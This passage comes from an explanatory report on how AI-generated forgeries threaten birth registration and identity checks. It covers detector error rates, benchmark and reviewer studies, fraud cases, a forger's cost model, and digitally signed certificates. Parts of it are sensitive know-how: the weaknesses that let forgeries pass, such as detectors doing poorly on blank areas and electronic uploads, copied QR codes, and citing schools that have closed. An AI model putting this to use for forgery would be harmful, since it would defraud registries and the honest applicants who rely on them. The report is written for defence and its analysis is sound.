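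Registrars can still expose a forgery by comparing the documents supporting a late registration, even when each one looks convincing. Ren and colleagues' agents produced pages that looked right but contained contradictory numbers, and a registrar could find similar mistakes without knowing anything about image models.

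## How often people and software catch AI-made documents

Clerks and software can both accept a forgery or reject a genuine document. Counting only one of these mistakes is misleading, because a clerk who rejected every document would never miss a forgery but would turn away every honest applicant.

### Two error rates and a threshold

Specialists use two measures borrowed from tests of face and fingerprint scanners. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of forged documents that a detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine documents that it rejects as forged. *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login, uses the equivalent terms document false accept rate and document false reject rate. It also has a separate rate for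 attempts in which the system cannot get a good enough image, so a faded certificate that a camera can't read may never appear among the false rejections, even though its owner has failed the check.

Most detectors give each document a score, and the office accepts documents that score above a threshold it chooses. Suppose five genuine certificates score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55, and five forgeries score 0.85, 0.60, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, the office accepts every genuine certificate and two forgeries, so BPCER is zero and APCER is 40 per cent. With a threshold of 0.88, it rejects every forgery but also three genuine certificates, so APCER is zero and BPCER is 60 per cent.

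Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. Testers therefore often fix one rate and report the other, for example the share of genuine papers rejected (BPCER) at the threshold where 1 per cent of forgeries pass. To reduce both rates, the office needs a detector whose scores for genuine and forged papers overlap less.

### Nine detectors and 140 forged cards

Das and colleagues made this comparison in July 2026. They rebuilt the layouts of identity documents, including European and Indian ones, from public reference images, then used generative editing to insert new text and faces. They printed 140 different cards on plastic and captured each with four devices, which gave 560 images of forgeries. For comparison, they used 136 images of genuine identity documents taken under matching conditions.

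Four of the nine detectors were general-purpose AI models from OpenAI and Google, prompted to give a verdict and a confidence score. The other five were image models trained to spot forged or copied images. None had been exposed to the test cards before.

| Detector | Forgeries accepted, default setting (APCER, %) | Genuine rejected, default setting (BPCER, %) | Genuine rejected if 10% of forgeries get in (%) | Genuine rejected if 1% of forgeries get in (%) |
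| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 37.1 | 5.9 | 26.5 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37.1 | 0.0 | 51.5 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 | 17.6 | 42.2 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7 | 2.9 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| DINOv2 | 27.1 | 38.2 | 73.5 | 97.1 |
| AS-DPAD | 27.9 | 32.4 | 49.3 | 79.4 |
| EdgeDoc | 30.7 | 76.5 | 97.1 | 97.8 |
| Sunlight | 25.0 | 61.8 | 91.2 | 94.1 |
| Two-Branch | 32.1 | 82.4 | 91.2 | 100.0 |

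At their default settings, the detectors accepted between a quarter and just over a third of the forgeries as genuine. When the researchers tightened the threshold so that only 1 per cent of forgeries passed, every detector rejected more than 70 per cent of the genuine documents. Das and colleagues concluded that none was reliable enough to be used alone where security matters.

Results at a default setting can be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected only 3 per cent of genuine documents by default but all of them at the strictest setting. This is probably because it gave some forgeries its highest confidence score, so no threshold could exclude them without excluding everything else.

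The figures for either GPT-5 or GPT-5 Mini may contain a copying error. Both models are listed as accepting 37.14 per cent of the forgeries, and the mean and spread of their scores on those images also match to three decimal places. Two different models are unlikely to produce identical results on 560 images.

The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of images suggests, because four pictures of one card are not four independent tests. Das and colleagues call the exercise a stress test and warn against treating it as certification. All the forgeries were printed cards that someone had photographed, so the results may overstate how often offices that accept uploaded images would catch forgeries.

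### What the rates mean for one office

Four-fifths of the images in that test were forgeries. In a passport office nearly all applicants are presumably honest, so a rejection there is more likely to be a mistake than it was in the test.

Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications, each with one document, and checks them with GPT-5 at the default setting. If 1 per cent of the documents are forged, the model catches about 63 of the 100 forgeries, because its APCER (the share of forgeries it accepts as genuine) is 37.14 per cent. Its BPCER (the share of genuine documents it flags as forged) is 5.88 per cent, so it also flags about 582 of the 9,900 genuine documents. Roughly one in ten of the 645 or so flagged files contains a forgery.

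If p is the share of applications that are forged, the share of flagged files that really are forged is

p × (1 − APCER) ÷ [p × (1 − APCER) + (1 − p) × BPCER].

Applied to GPT-5 at the stricter settings, the formula gives these results for the same office:

| Setting | Forgeries caught | Forgeries missed | Honest applicants flagged | Forgeries among flagged files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
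| Default | 63 | 37 | 582 | 9.8% |
| Lets in 10% of forgeries | 90 | 10 | 2,621 | 3.3% |
| Lets in 5% of forgeries | 95 | 5 | 3,203 | 2.9% |
| Lets in 1% of forgeries | 99 | 1 | 7,746 | 1.3% |

Moving from the default to the next setting catches 27 more forgeries and flags 2,039 more honest people, about 75 for each extra forgery.

The 1 per cent is an assumption, since registries don't know what share of the papers they receive are forged. If the true share were one in a thousand, the default setting would catch 6 forgeries and flag 587 honest applicants. If it were one in ten, it would catch 629 forgeries and flag 529 honest applicants, so most flags would be correct. The BPCER is also uncertain. GPT-5 rejected 8 of only 136 genuine documents, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 11 per cent. At those rates, between about 300 and 1,100 honest applicants would be flagged.

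The 582 people who were entitled to apply wait for a reply if the office asks the registry about each flagged certificate, but lose their applications if it treats the flag as proof. A weak detector can still help staff choose which papers to check first, provided that they don't treat unflagged papers as verified, because 37 of those are forgeries.

### Commercial products for ID cards

Companies that sell document checks to banks and governments train their software on large private collections of real cards, so it may do better than the public models. The US Department of Homeland Security tested seven such products from unnamed vendors in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. The testers used identity documents from Maryland and California, along with fakes that the department's investigators helped supply. The tests therefore measured how well the products caught forged cards in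 general, rather than AI-made ones.

Five of the seven document validation products accepted more fakes than the US Department of Homeland Security's threshold allowed, and four rejected too many genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Only one met both thresholds. The worst rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10 per cent of the fakes, whereas rejecting 97 per cent of all documents at random would have let through only 3 per cent of the fakes.

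The firm Incode later identified one of the better products as its own. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reported that the product rejected 0.6 per cent of genuine documents and accepted 13.79 per cent of fakes. In the imaginary passport office, it would catch 86 forgeries, miss 14 and flag about 59 honest applicants. More than half its flags would be correct, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's, but the two were tested on different cards and fakes.

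A product that works on Californian identity cards may not work on birth certificates. In an earlier round with twelve systems, the Department of Homeland Security found that results varied with the state that issued the card and the phone that photographed it, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. American birth certificates come in thousands of versions, and no vendor is likely to have collected many examples of every one.

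After that round the department advised buyers to choose systems with error rates below 10 per cent, and the federal guidelines on digital identity now include this advice. If 100 of 10,000 applicants submitted forgeries, software that only just met the standard for both missed forgeries and false alarms would catch about 90 of the forgeries and flag about 990 honest applicants.

### Why pages of text are harder to judge than photographs

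Registrars mostly see printed pages, but many detectors of AI images were trained on ordinary photographs. *Beyond Natural Images*, published in September 2026, tests how much this difference matters. The researchers took 545 photographs of documents such as books, receipts and tickets, and 545 of everyday scenes. They ran both sets through the same image generators at the same settings and saved the results in the same format, so any difference in how easily software caught the fakes should come from what the pictures showed.

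The study scored six detectors by AUC, the area under a curve that plots forgeries caught against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine image. A detector that guesses scores 50 per cent and a perfect one 100. The mean AUC was about 7 points lower on documents than on natural scenes. All six detectors did worse on documents, but two of the weaker ones accounted for roughly two-thirds of the drop.

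DDA, the strongest detector, caught 73 per cent of the fake scenes but only 59 per cent of the fake documents when its threshold was set to reject 5 per cent of genuine images. Its APCER, the share of fakes it missed, was therefore 27 per cent for scenes and 41 per cent for documents.

Blank paper explains part of this. Generators tend to leave traces around the edges of letters, so empty margins contain few of them. In tests on pieces cut from the documents, DDA caught 45 per cent of fakes in pieces without text and 63 per cent in pieces dense with text. Most detectors also did better on pieces with more text, but OmniAID did not. Many detectors examine only the middle of a page, which may be the least informative part.

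Text also shifts the scores of genuine pages. To reject 5 per cent of them, the detector B-Free needed a threshold of 0.78 for blank areas and 0.21 for dense text. At a single threshold of 0.5, it would reject too many genuine blank areas and let through too many forged paragraphs. This helps explain why an earlier benchmark, TextFake, found that dense text made detection less accurate. A registry using such software might need one threshold for a full-page affidavit and another for a certificate with a few typed lines.

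The same researchers then built a larger collection, AIGDoc, with 27,000 AI-made images from 13 generators and editing tools. Half the images in each test were genuine, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Nine existing detectors averaged between 51 and 70 per cent. The researchers also trained their own detector on 46,000 real photographs of documents and their reconstructions, and applied it to the densest text on each page. It averaged 85 per cent.

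Averages hide large differences between tools. On whole documents made by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, eight of the nine existing detectors scored between 47 and 52 per cent, while the specially trained one scored 84. When Google's Nano Banana 2 changed a few words in a photographed document, even the specially trained detector scored only 61 per cent.

Images of electronic documents not captured by a camera were the hardest to judge. The specially trained detector scored exactly 50 per cent on those edited with Nano Banana 2. When another tool was used for the editing, a detector called SICA was right only 8 per cent of the time, so it must have accepted most of the forgeries and rejected most of the genuine files. Registries that accept uploads receive many electronic documents of this kind.

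### Better scores and what they leave out

Some published results are much better. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (May 2026) reports 95.77 per cent accuracy for a new detector on a collection of GPT-Image-2 images. If the detector were equally accurate on genuine and forged documents, and did as well on an office's own papers, it would catch 96 of the 100 forgeries but also flag about 419 honest applicants. Fewer than one in five flags would be correct.

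The second assumption is doubtful. SICA was also meant to handle every kind of fake image, including forged documents, but it averaged 54 per cent on AIGDoc.

Some test collections also leave out genuine documents, so they can't be used to measure how often a detector wrongly flags those documents as forged (its BPCER). *Venus-DeFakerOne* reports scores on two widely used collections of altered documents, DocTamper and T-SROIE, but neither contains any genuine images, according to *TextShield-R1* (Qu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). A detector could score well on both by calling everything forged. Qu and colleagues built a replacement with about 45,000 fake and 45,000 genuine images in 16 languages.

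General-purpose models may be improving faster than specialised detectors. Das and colleagues queried GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on 1 June 2026, and both models' makers have since released newer ones. The best evidence on these successors concerns prose. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (November 2026) compares 61 models and finds that accuracy at recognising AI writing is closely correlated with general ability. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts, and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none.

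Newer models may well do better on document images too, but the prose result doesn't show whether they do. A school record is mostly names, dates and a stamp, so it has little prose to analyse. An affidavit has more, but an honest witness may use a chatbot to help write one, and a liar may write without help. Even a perfect detector of AI prose would therefore show only who drafted the statement, not whether it was true.

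### What human reviewers noticed

In a study of more than 3,000 receipts and forms forged with GPT-Image-2, people identified the fakes correctly 50.1 per cent of the time, about as often as they would by guessing, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*. GPT-Image-2 could not reliably recognise its own forgeries either.

In October 2026, Ren and colleagues tested three experienced reviewers on the bank statements, payslips and tax forms that AI agents had edited. The reviewers were freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors, and each was paid 25 or 30 dollars. Ren and colleagues asked each of them to review one invented applicant's papers as usual and note any problems, including doubts about authenticity, but did not tell them that the files were forged.

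The reviewers made 132 judgements. They cleared the file in 115, called it suspicious in 15 and said it contained too little information in 2. Ren and colleagues then compared every stated concern with the genuine original. Only 14 of the 132 judgements (10.6 per cent) included a concern that matched an actual edit. All 14 were about mismatched identifiers rather than the look of the page.

Reviewers objected to seven savings statements because transactions looked cropped and backgrounds uneven, but the bank's real statements look like that. They also suspected three files because of an unusually large transfer, a set of zero balances and some very small tax amounts, but these figures were genuine. Counting every file labelled suspicious as a success would have overstated how well the reviewers did.

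They noticed mismatches more often within a file than between files. They reported 9 of 23 cases where an identifier disagreed within one file, but only 5 of 78 where it disagreed only between files. They raised no concern that traced to an edit in the 31 files with no mismatch. A registrar handling a late registration has to make the harder comparison between files, checking a baptismal certificate, a school record and an affidavit against each other.

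Software could compare names and numbers across a file without tiring, but the details in genuine documents can also fail to match. Ren and colleagues did not measure how many genuine applications such a comparison would flag.

Their study is too small to give a detection rate for the profession. Each of the three reviewers had a different set of documents, so a reviewer's skill can't be separated from the difficulty of the set. One reviewer also corrected a submission afterwards, changing 18 files from suspicious to clear. Because every file was forged, the study gives no BPCER, and a reviewer who called everything suspicious would have appeared to catch every forgery. Ren and colleagues' commercial interest is another reason to repeat the study independently.

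One proposal is a larger trial that mixes genuine and forged files and records what the reviewers do. A registry could run its own version by slipping forged birth notifications and school records in among genuine ones, then counting how many forgeries its registrars accept and how many genuine documents they refuse.

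## Where AI-made papers enter registration and what they change

Clerks, experienced reviewers and detection software all accept some AI-made documents as genuine. A better forgery can mislead a registrar who decides on the papers alone, but it makes no difference when a clerk looks up the register entry.

### Late registration

Late registration is the most exposed point because a registrar decides once, based on old papers, and every later source check confirms the result. The decision can rest on very little evidence. Dublin People's *Cousins to be jailed for passport fraud* (2026) describes an Irish case in which somebody swore a declaration and registered the birth of a "David O'Donnell", who was supposedly already 29. A passport application in his name followed in 2019, ten years after the registration.

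A person can swear a false declaration without AI. AI helps a forger more when the registrar asks for several documents that should agree, as Philippine registries may. The forger then has to invent parents, an address and a school, and repeat them consistently in a baptismal certificate, a school record and a witness's statement, each in the style of its supposed issuer and decade. A language model can draft the whole set from one list of facts.

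People already assemble such sets of documents without AI. The inspector general of the US Social Security Administration reports that in August 2022 a man applied for a Maryland driving licence in the name of a prisoner in New York (SSA OIG, 2026). His papers included a forged birth certificate, forged loan documents, bank records and a tax form with the prisoner's Social Security number. Federal agents began investigating him only after he applied for a passport the following year.

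A registrar can expose even a perfect set of forged papers by asking the school or parish for its own record. A careful forger will therefore name a school that has closed or a parish whose registers have burned. Honest applicants also come from such places, so the registrar can't treat a missing archive as a sign of fraud.

### Uploads and decisions on the file

An office that accepts uploads cannot run the tests that need an original document. It also makes fraud safer for the applicant, who need not appear at a counter or even be in the country. Cox reports that fake North Korean IT workers were among the users of the OnlyFake website, and the threat of prison in the country they were deceiving would have done little to deter them.

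Registries can limit the damage for births if hospitals notify them directly, because the parents' upload then has to match a record they never handled. Home births and births from decades ago usually have no such record.

Some offices also decide cases without a hearing. Canada's refugee tribunal accepted 45,500 asylum claims this way between 2019 and 2025, about 12 per cent of the claims it finalised, according to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration (CIMM)* (2026). The tribunal counts birth certificates, police reports and medical reports among the evidence that can support such a claim. Yousif (2026), a former member of the board, criticised the practice in a commentary for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank.

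The board does not rely on paper alone, however. Officers first interview every claimant in person and take biometrics, and only types of claim that succeed in at least 80 per cent of hearings qualify for the shorter route. About 60 per cent of the 29,300 files sent down that route in 2025 still had a hearing. Birth registration by upload, with no interview, would have fewer safeguards.

### Foreign certificates

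A clerk who knows the local certificates well may never have seen one from the applicant's country. In November 2026, the US State Department announced that visa applicants from a South American country had used fraudulent police and court certificates to hide criminal records (Mendoza, 2026, *U.S. Unveils Visa Fraud Networks*). The department blamed gaps in document security in the applicants' home countries.

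Questioning people sometimes exposes forgeries that document inspection missed. Free Press Journal's *Mumbai News* reported that a 19-year-old from India allegedly obtained a Canadian student visa with forged mark sheets, and that an Indian immigration officer at Mumbai airport later became suspicious when the teenager could not answer questions properly.

Honest people, like forgers, can use AI to get past a language barrier. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, discusses a British asylum appeal in which a witness's letter had been translated with ChatGPT. Such a letter may contain typical AI phrasing even if the original is entirely true, so when a foreign paper "looks like AI", there is reason to ask for the original.

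Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Consequences of immigration and citizenship fraud* lists contacting the issuing authority as one of the department's checks. That check works only if the foreign authority keeps usable records and replies.

### Banks and schools

A bank opening an account or a school admitting a child may accept a birth certificate without checking with the registry. The certificate then only has to look genuine to one member of staff, and a crude counterfeit often does, so AI improves the forger's chances only slightly.

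Schools matter more than they seem to because they create their own records. If a school copies a false birthplace from a counterfeit certificate into its admission register, the child then has a genuine school record of the false birthplace. Years later, when the counterfeit is no longer on file, a registrar handling a late registration could write to the school, receive an honest confirmation and make a false entry.

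### Bribed staff, stolen logins and register checks

More convincing forged documents add almost nothing to a fraud that starts inside the registry. The Amroha thieves needed passwords, and a clerk who sells entries can put any papers in the file. AI might help someone write an email that tricks a registrar into revealing a password, but better account security would stop that fraud, while closer inspection of certificates would not.

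The quality of a counterfeit matters almost as little when an office checks the certificate against the register. When a Mumbai man applied for a passport, police sent his birth certificate to Kalaburagi, the city in Karnataka that had supposedly issued it. The registrar found no entry for the certificate, dated 15 April 1993, Free Press Journal reported.

The weak point was the delay between 24 July, when the man showed his papers, and 9 December, the date of the registrar's letter. An office under pressure to issue passports within weeks will be tempted to go ahead without the answer, and a convincing certificate makes that easier to justify.

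### The forger's calculation

A forger, or a customer buying from one, can expect to gain from an attempt when

p × V > c + q × L

where p is the chance of success, V the value of succeeding, c the cost of the attempt, q the chance of being caught and L the loss from the penalty. Suppose that success is worth 50,000 rupees, a figure chosen only for illustration. Leaving penalties aside, papers costing 2,500 rupees, the top price in the Mumbai shops, pay for themselves if at least 5 per cent of attempts succeed. At the Bhopal website's 20 rupees, the break-even chance falls to 0.04 per cent, or one success in 2,500 attempts.

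The last column of the table assumes a 1 per cent chance of being caught and a penalty worth 100,000 rupees, which adds 1,000 rupees to the expected cost of every attempt.

| Cost of the papers (rupees) | Break-even chance, no penalty | Break-even chance, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 | 5% | 7% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 2.04% |

Once a certificate costs 20 rupees, the expected penalty makes up 98 per cent of the forger's costs, so making the certificate free would lower the break-even chance only from 2.04 to 2 per cent. An office can then discourage fraud by lowering p through source checks, or by catching and punishing more people.

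There is also no clear evidence that AI caused these prices. The 100 rupees in the table is what Delhi police paid a website they were investigating in July 2026, The Pioneer reported. Officers entered invented details, uploaded a photograph and received a forged Aadhaar card and a forged voter card. The site also offered birth and death certificates. Police did not mention AI, and a form that fills in a template would be enough to produce these documents.

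AI could still cut the cost of papers made for one person. IBTimes UK's *Three Arrested Over Alleged £4,500 UK Asylum Fraud Network Using Staged Photos* (2026) reports that British officers arrested three people in October 2026 over an alleged network selling asylum evidence to migrants. The network allegedly charged £4,500 for evidence that included staged photographs meant to prove that men were gay. If the allegation is true, somebody had to invent each story and collect evidence to fit it, and the price gives an idea of what that labour used to cost, including the sellers' profit.

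Consistency is probably worth more to the forger than the saving. If a late registration has five supporting papers, and the registrar has a 10 per cent chance of spotting a fault in each, independently of the others, the whole set passes 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). If AI lowers that chance to 2 per cent, the set passes 90 per cent of the time. With V at 50,000 rupees, the improvement is worth about 15,700 rupees an attempt, more than six times the saving from paying 20 rupees instead of 2,500.

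Forgers would gain less in an office where nobody compares the papers. In the loan study, most mismatches between files went unnoticed, so forgers may already be getting away with inconsistent sets.

### More applications than staff can check

Forged papers can also do harm through their numbers. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders argue that many institutions relied on the effort of writing to limit submissions, and that the people reading them could not keep up once AI removed that effort. Their first example is *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated, and later reopened.

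For certificates, the argument concerns the share that staff have time to check. Suppose a passport office receives 1,000 certificates a month and can query 900 of them, chosen at random. A counterfeit then has a 10 per cent chance of not being queried. If applications double but staffing stays the same, the office queries 900 out of 2,000, and that chance rises to 55 per cent. The extra applications could all come from honest people who found the form easier to complete with a chatbot.

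The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada is dealing with a mild form of this. Western Standard, citing *The Globe and Mail*, reported that submissions padded with AI text make board members' work harder without strengthening the claims, and that staff spend time looking for court rulings that do not exist. The board had about 300,000 claims pending at the end of 2025 and expects a smaller budget in 2026–27. In its *Practice notice*, in force since 7 September 2026, the board forbids parties to use AI to draft affidavits, witness statements or their own accounts, and tells them not to pad their submissions with it. Spelling and grammar checkers are still allowed.

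Civil registries have some natural protection, because each false birth needs somebody to use it and mass fraud leaves links between cases. In New Canadian Media's *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada's immigration fraud battle*, a Toronto lawyer describes a 2019 case in which a single credit card connected many immigration applications. Investigators then found the same bank statements and job papers reused across dozens of files. The Bhopal passport applicants were similarly linked by a shared monastery address.

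AI weakens part of that protection. A forger can now give every applicant a different bank statement at no extra cost, so a search for identical papers would find nothing. But AI does not supply forty addresses or credit cards, so offices that compare those details would still notice the pattern.

### Documented cases

There are few publicly documented cases of AI-made papers being given to government offices, and the clearest come from immigration rather than civil registration. Canada's immigration department told New Canadian Media that it had found fraudulent applications generated with AI. It would not describe the techniques, or say how many such applications it had found or whether it counted them separately. It also said that applicants and their representatives increasingly use AI to prepare letters and forms, often innocently.

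Other cases are less closely related to registration. In Taiwan, prosecutors charged seven people in 2024 over forged passports with portraits that AI had blended from similar faces, according to news reports collected in OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Passports Lead to Arrests in Taiwan* (2024). The New Indian Express' *Mumbai man held over fake PMO ID card used ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Mumbai police told a court a man had used ChatGPT to make an identity card of the Indian prime minister's office. Police arrested him at a shopping mall, and the card was not part of any application.

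Some AI fraud reported as an immigration issue targets the migrants themselves. *Need and Greed* (Krajelis, 2026) describes American swindlers who moved from fake contracts to fake benefit notices and then to fake court hearings on Zoom. A victim who takes one of these notices to a government office unknowingly presents a forgery.

Two fraud cases in Minnesota offer an analogy. Four men billed Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, for housing help that they had not given or had greatly exaggerated. When insurers asked for supporting documents, the men made them with ChatGPT, according to the Justice Department's *Four Men Plead Guilty to $2M Minnesota Medicaid Fraud*. They took about $2.2 million and pleaded guilty in July 2026. In a separate fraud of about $3.5 million, two men answered similar requests with invented emails and client notes made with ChatGPT, according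 to the IRS's *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud*.

In both cases, asking for more evidence produced more forged evidence, and a registrar who responds to doubt by asking for another document may get the same result. The comparison is limited because these records came from the businesses under suspicion, whereas a registrar can check a school record with the school. Both frauds also began in 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, so AI helped to conceal them but did not make them possible.

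### Why few reported cases prove little

An office that finds a counterfeit seldom needs to know how the forger made it. In Kalaburagi, the registrar could report that there was no entry, which gave the police their case. Crimesite's *Braziliaanse politie ontdekt handel in officiële paspoorten voor buitenlandse criminelen* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Brazilian police broke up a network that had used forged birth certificates to get genuine Brazilian passports for foreigners. The article does not mention AI, so it is unclear whether the forgers used it.

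Suppose applicants submit 1,000 AI-made papers in a year, staff notice 100 of them, and investigators determine how 10 of those were made. At most 10 could be publicly identified as AI forgeries, and offices that keep their methods secret, as Canada's does, would publish fewer.

Discovery is also slow. A Gujarat businessman allegedly obtained a second passport in July 2024 using forged rental agreements, and police arrested him in September 2026 after a confidential tip, according to IANS's *Passport deposited in ED case, 'lost' report used to get second one* (2026). Frauds committed with 2026 image models may not be discovered until 2028 or later.

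A rise in forgeries is weak evidence that AI is producing them. *Italy warns students over forged papers* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported in September that Italy's embassy in Pakistan had described an "unprecedented surge" in dubious or forged papers for study visas. The embassy did not name a cause. AI is a plausible one, but so are more applicants and stricter checking.

### Whether paper proof can survive

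People who deal with uploaded papers every day are the most alarmed. Experian's fraud chief calls AI documents "near impossible" to detect (Tchetchenian, 2026), though the remark concerned mortgage applications and Experian sells fraud checks to lenders. Max Berger, an immigration lawyer quoted by Western Standard, fears that AI could replace the "ghost consultants" who invent refugee stories for a fee, since it does the same work for free. He sees oral hearings as the main safeguard.

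Amandeep Hayer, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, told New Canadian Media that people who intend to commit fraud will find a way with or without AI. Older evidence supports that view. Judicial Watch, a conservative campaign group, recounts that a US government investigator applied for four passports with false papers before generative AI existed and obtained all four. One application used a false New York birth certificate, a fake Florida driving licence and the Social Security number of a man who had died more than 40 years earlier. The investigators concluded that even "minimal counterfeiting capabilities" were enough.

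That test is also a reason not to take comfort from Hayer's argument. If paper proof failed four times out of four against an ordinary forger, it was already weak, and cheaper forgery lets more people exploit it. The case for treating insiders as the main problem is stronger for false entries, because compromised offices and accounts produced the largest known batches. But large batches are also the easiest to find, and a late registration obtained with good forged papers is harder to pick out from honest ones.

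As more offices query registers directly, counterfeit certificates will stop being worth making, and a fraudster will need a false entry in the register itself. Getting one means corrupting an official, stealing a login or deceiving a registrar with supporting papers. AI makes only the last of these much easier. How much that matters depends on how many people still have to register late. In eastern Africa, well under half of young children are registered, so millions may be registering late for decades.

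## Certificates with digital signatures and online register checks

Registries now have two quick ways to let other offices confirm a certificate. They can sign each certificate electronically, so that a clerk can use a phone to check it without contacting anyone, or they can let the clerk look up the entry online. Some registries do both.

### How a registry signs a certificate

To sign a birth certificate digitally, a registry's computer can put the fields (name, date and place of birth, parents, entry number) in a fixed order as one string of text. It runs the text through a hash function, a published formula that turns text of any length into a number of fixed size. It then combines that number with a secret key that only the registry holds to produce the digital signature. The computer writes the fields and the signature into a QR code and prints it on the certificate. A QR code can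 hold up to almost 3,000 bytes, which is enough for a page of details and a signature but not for a good scan of an old register page.

The clerk's software reads the fields from the code, hashes them again and uses the registry's public key to check whether the signature matches. A passport office can store the public key in advance and check certificates offline.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows why changing one letter breaks the signature. Let the hash be the sum of the letters' positions in the alphabet, so that ASHA gives 1 + 19 + 8 + 1 = 29. The public key is the pair of numbers 3 and 33, and the secret key is 7. To sign, the registry raises 29 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

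29⁷ mod 33 = 17

To check the signature, the clerk's software raises 17 to the third power and again keeps the remainder:

17³ mod 33 = 29

This equals the hash, so the software accepts the certificate. If a forger changes the name to USHA, the letters add up to 49, which leaves 16 when divided by 33. The signature still gives 29, so the software rejects the certificate. The forger would need the signature 25, because 25³ leaves 16 when divided by 33. The registry could calculate this signature with its secret key.

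With numbers this small, anyone could find 25 by trying every possibility, or recover the secret key by noticing that 33 is 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and only the registry knows their factors. Adding up letters is also a poor hash, because anagrams have the same total. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, and changing one letter of the input typically flips about half of them.

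### QR codes without a signature

A QR code is text that a camera can read. The Pioneer reported that when Delhi police tested the forgery website in July 2026, the QR code on their fake Aadhaar card contained only the details they had typed into the site's form. An ordinary phone camera would have shown a name and address that matched the print, because both came from the same form, but software checking for the ID agency's digital signature would have found none.

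Police arrested one man in Daman and Diu, on India's west coast, and another in Patna, according to IANS's *Inter-state cyber forgery racket busted in Delhi* (2026). They also seized the site's source code and customer records. Those records could help them trace forgeries already in use.

A more careful forger could copy the QR code from a genuine certificate onto a page with a different name. The software would correctly report a valid signature, and the clerk would discover the fraud only by comparing the name on the screen with the name on the page. It's safer if the software displays the signed fields in full and the clerk copies the details from the screen.

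Some codes contain a link to the registry's website instead of signed data. A forger can replace it with a link to a lookalike site, so the clerk has to check the web address or type it in.

### Checking offline or asking the register

| | Signature check | Online lookup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connection | None, once the office has the public key | Needed every time |
| What the registry learns | Nothing | Which office checked whose certificate, and when |
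| What the clerk sees | Every field in the code | Anything from a yes or no to a full copy |
| Entry corrected after issue | Old version still passes | Current entry appears |
| Entry cancelled after issue | Still passes without a list of cancellations | Entry is missing or marked |
| Registry's server fails | No effect | No answer |

Corrections to civil records are common enough to matter, because each one can leave someone with an outdated certificate whose digital signature would remain valid. The Philippine Statistics Authority launched an online system in May 2026 for petitions to correct names, dates of birth and other details, and expects it to handle up to 180,000 requests a year, according to *Civil registry corrections made easier* (2026). By 30 April, 201 local registries were using the system and had processed 5,916 petitions, Daily Tribune (2026) reported.

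Cancelled certificates are more dangerous than outdated ones. In July 2026, officials in Bangkok had clear evidence of 24 cases in which a Thai man had falsely registered as a child's father, and were preparing to revoke the children's nationality, according to Voice TV (2026), a Thai news outlet. A signed certificate for any of these children would still pass offline checks after it was cancelled. The usual remedy is a revocation list of certificate numbers, which the clerk's software downloads at intervals. At 16 bytes a number, a list of all 1,820 certificates issued by the Amroha thieves would be about 29 kilobytes, smaller than most photographs. An office that updated its copy every night would be at most a day behind.

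Online checks are more up to date than digital signatures, but they make personal records accessible through a website. Chaiyaporn (2026) wrote in *How Thailand's Data Breaches Put Digital Government at Risk* that somebody could reportedly search for a Thai person's national ID details, address and vehicle for a few hundred baht. A registry can reduce this risk by responding only to people who enter a code printed on the certificate. It will still build up a log of who applied for which job, loan or passport, so it needs rules on who may read that log.

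### Who owns the key

A valid signature shows that somebody with a particular secret key signed the text. The clerk also has to know that the key belongs to the registry. Normally a trusted authority vouches for this by signing a statement that links the registry's name to its public key.

*A forgery attack on the Block.co blockchain-based digital credential certification system* (Zonneveld, Rafaiani and Baldi, 2026) shows what can go wrong without an authority to verify issuers. Block.co certifies diplomas and other PDFs by storing their hashes on the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is extremely hard to alter. The researchers made a false degree certificate in the name of their own university in Ancona, Italy, and the service's website approved both the document and the issuer. The forgery worked because the service relied on what an issuer declared about itself, so the researchers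 did not have to break the hashing or alter the ledger.

Its results page showed two confirmations of the issuer's identity for a genuine certificate and one for the forgery, but a clerk would have had to know that two were normal to suspect a forgery.

Zonneveld and colleagues reported the flaw in May 2025. A year later they found that their forgery still passed, and they reported it again on 3 June 2026. The company then confirmed the problem and temporarily suspended its verification service, so honest holders could not use it either.

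They conclude that certification without any central authority is infeasible, because somebody has to connect the issuer's real identity to its digital one. This matters less for civil registration than for a worldwide market in diplomas, since the law already decides who is a registrar and a government can publish the keys. One advantage of a blockchain is that people can verify a document after its issuer has disappeared. That would help families whose registry burned in a war, although a registry could provide much the same protection by keeping copies of its keys and records abroad.

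### Valid signatures on false entries

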